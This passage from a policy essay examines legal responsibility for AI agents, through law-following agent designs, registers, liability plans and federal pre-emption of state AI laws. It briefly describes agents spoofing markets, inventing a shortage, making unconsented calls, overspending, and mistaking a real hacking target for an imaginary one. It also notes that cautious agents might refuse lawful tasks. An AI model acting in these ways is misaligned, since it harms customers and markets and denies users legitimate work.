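O'Keefe and his coauthors would try to prevent illegal acts instead of tracing them afterwards. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes settings so that they refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help their users. According to The Regulatory Review, they think future agents could identify the relevant law, keep up with changes and ask for help with difficult cases, so programmers would not have to translate every statute into code.

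Designing agents to recognise illegal actions and refuse them could reduce the gap in rules that require intent. If a trading agent learns on its own to spoof the market and no human is guilty, the threat of punishment may come too late to help. An agent that recognised spoofing as illegal and refused to do it would not place the orders.

The proposal would probably not have prevented the order for 100 cartridges, because ordering too much ink is not a crime. It might have if the agent's legal duties included staying within its authority, as a human agent's do. The agent would then have had to compare the price with the $80 limit before paying, but a basic spending check would achieve the same thing. The proposal would do more to restrain the ink shop's sales agent, which ought to refuse to invent a shortage or to phone thousands of former customers without their consent.

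The drawback is that agents would sometimes refuse lawful tasks, because the law is often unclear. For example, after a judge's order against Perplexity in March 2026, a cautious agent would have refused to shop on Amazon until an appeals court lifted the order in August.

An agent can also misunderstand its situation. A model that mistakes a real target for an imaginary one, as Anthropic's models may have done in the 2026 break-ins, may conclude that no law applies, even with a thorough knowledge of the hacking statute. Law-following agents are worth developing for government and finance, where an illegal act could do great damage, but they would still need technical limits that do not depend on their judgment.

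### The "legal attribution gap"

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is missing infrastructure. Technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it, whether someone validly gave it authority, or who owns the data and other value it produces. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap".

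One proposal would create a register that ties each AI system to at least one legal person. Each system would also have a machine-readable legal document setting out its authority, and software would check the system's acts in real time against that document and the applicable law. The responsible person could withdraw the authority at any time.

Of these proposals, this one is the most likely to have stopped the ink order, because the document would contain the $80 limit and the check would reject an $800 payment. But a payment card with an $80 limit would have done the same without a national register or any legal drafting. The check would be more valuable in a case like PocketOS, where the cloud host checked only the agent's token, though someone would still have had to write the right limit in advance.

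Blycha and colleagues overstate the gap when they argue that existing legal infrastructure cannot manage these risks. A small claims tribunal readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and state contract law already attributes most orders to the person whose software placed them. But evidence is often missing, and their argument is more persuasive when agents from several companies act together and no single company's records show what happened.

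They also warn that strict liability could discourage people from using agents if users have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. Ohm nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley's plan, as Roll Call describes it, is milder. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In the ink example, neither the office nor the assistant's developer seems to have been reckless, so the plan would probably hold neither liable.

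### What federal pre-emption would leave

States have written many of the laws that name AI, and the Trump administration wants to override some of them. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and deny some broadband funding to states that have them.

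The order cannot invalidate a state law by itself, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Invalidating one generally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The task force's first court case was a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

General state laws are much safer from federal pre-emption than laws written specifically for AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said shortly before the order that pre-emption would not apply to "generally applicable" state laws (Covington). The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress would also preserve state laws on fraud and consumer protection, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

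However, those proposals would stop states from burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Because buying ink is lawful without AI, a state law that required shopping agents to register might be invalid, but the contract law that binds the office to its order would still apply.

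The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, is narrower. It would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not general laws or laws on how people deploy and use AI (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). The override would expire after three years. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also preserves common-law remedies. California's AB 316 would probably survive, because it limits what defendants can argue in court and does not regulate model development. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

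A state that wanted to help the ink office would be safer amending its general contract law. It could extend the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's section on errors to cover mistakes by a buyer's own software, whether or not that software uses AI. This small change would help the office with its 100 cartridges more than the AI AGENT Act would. Sellers would face more cancellations, but buyers would still have to report the error promptly and return the goods unused.
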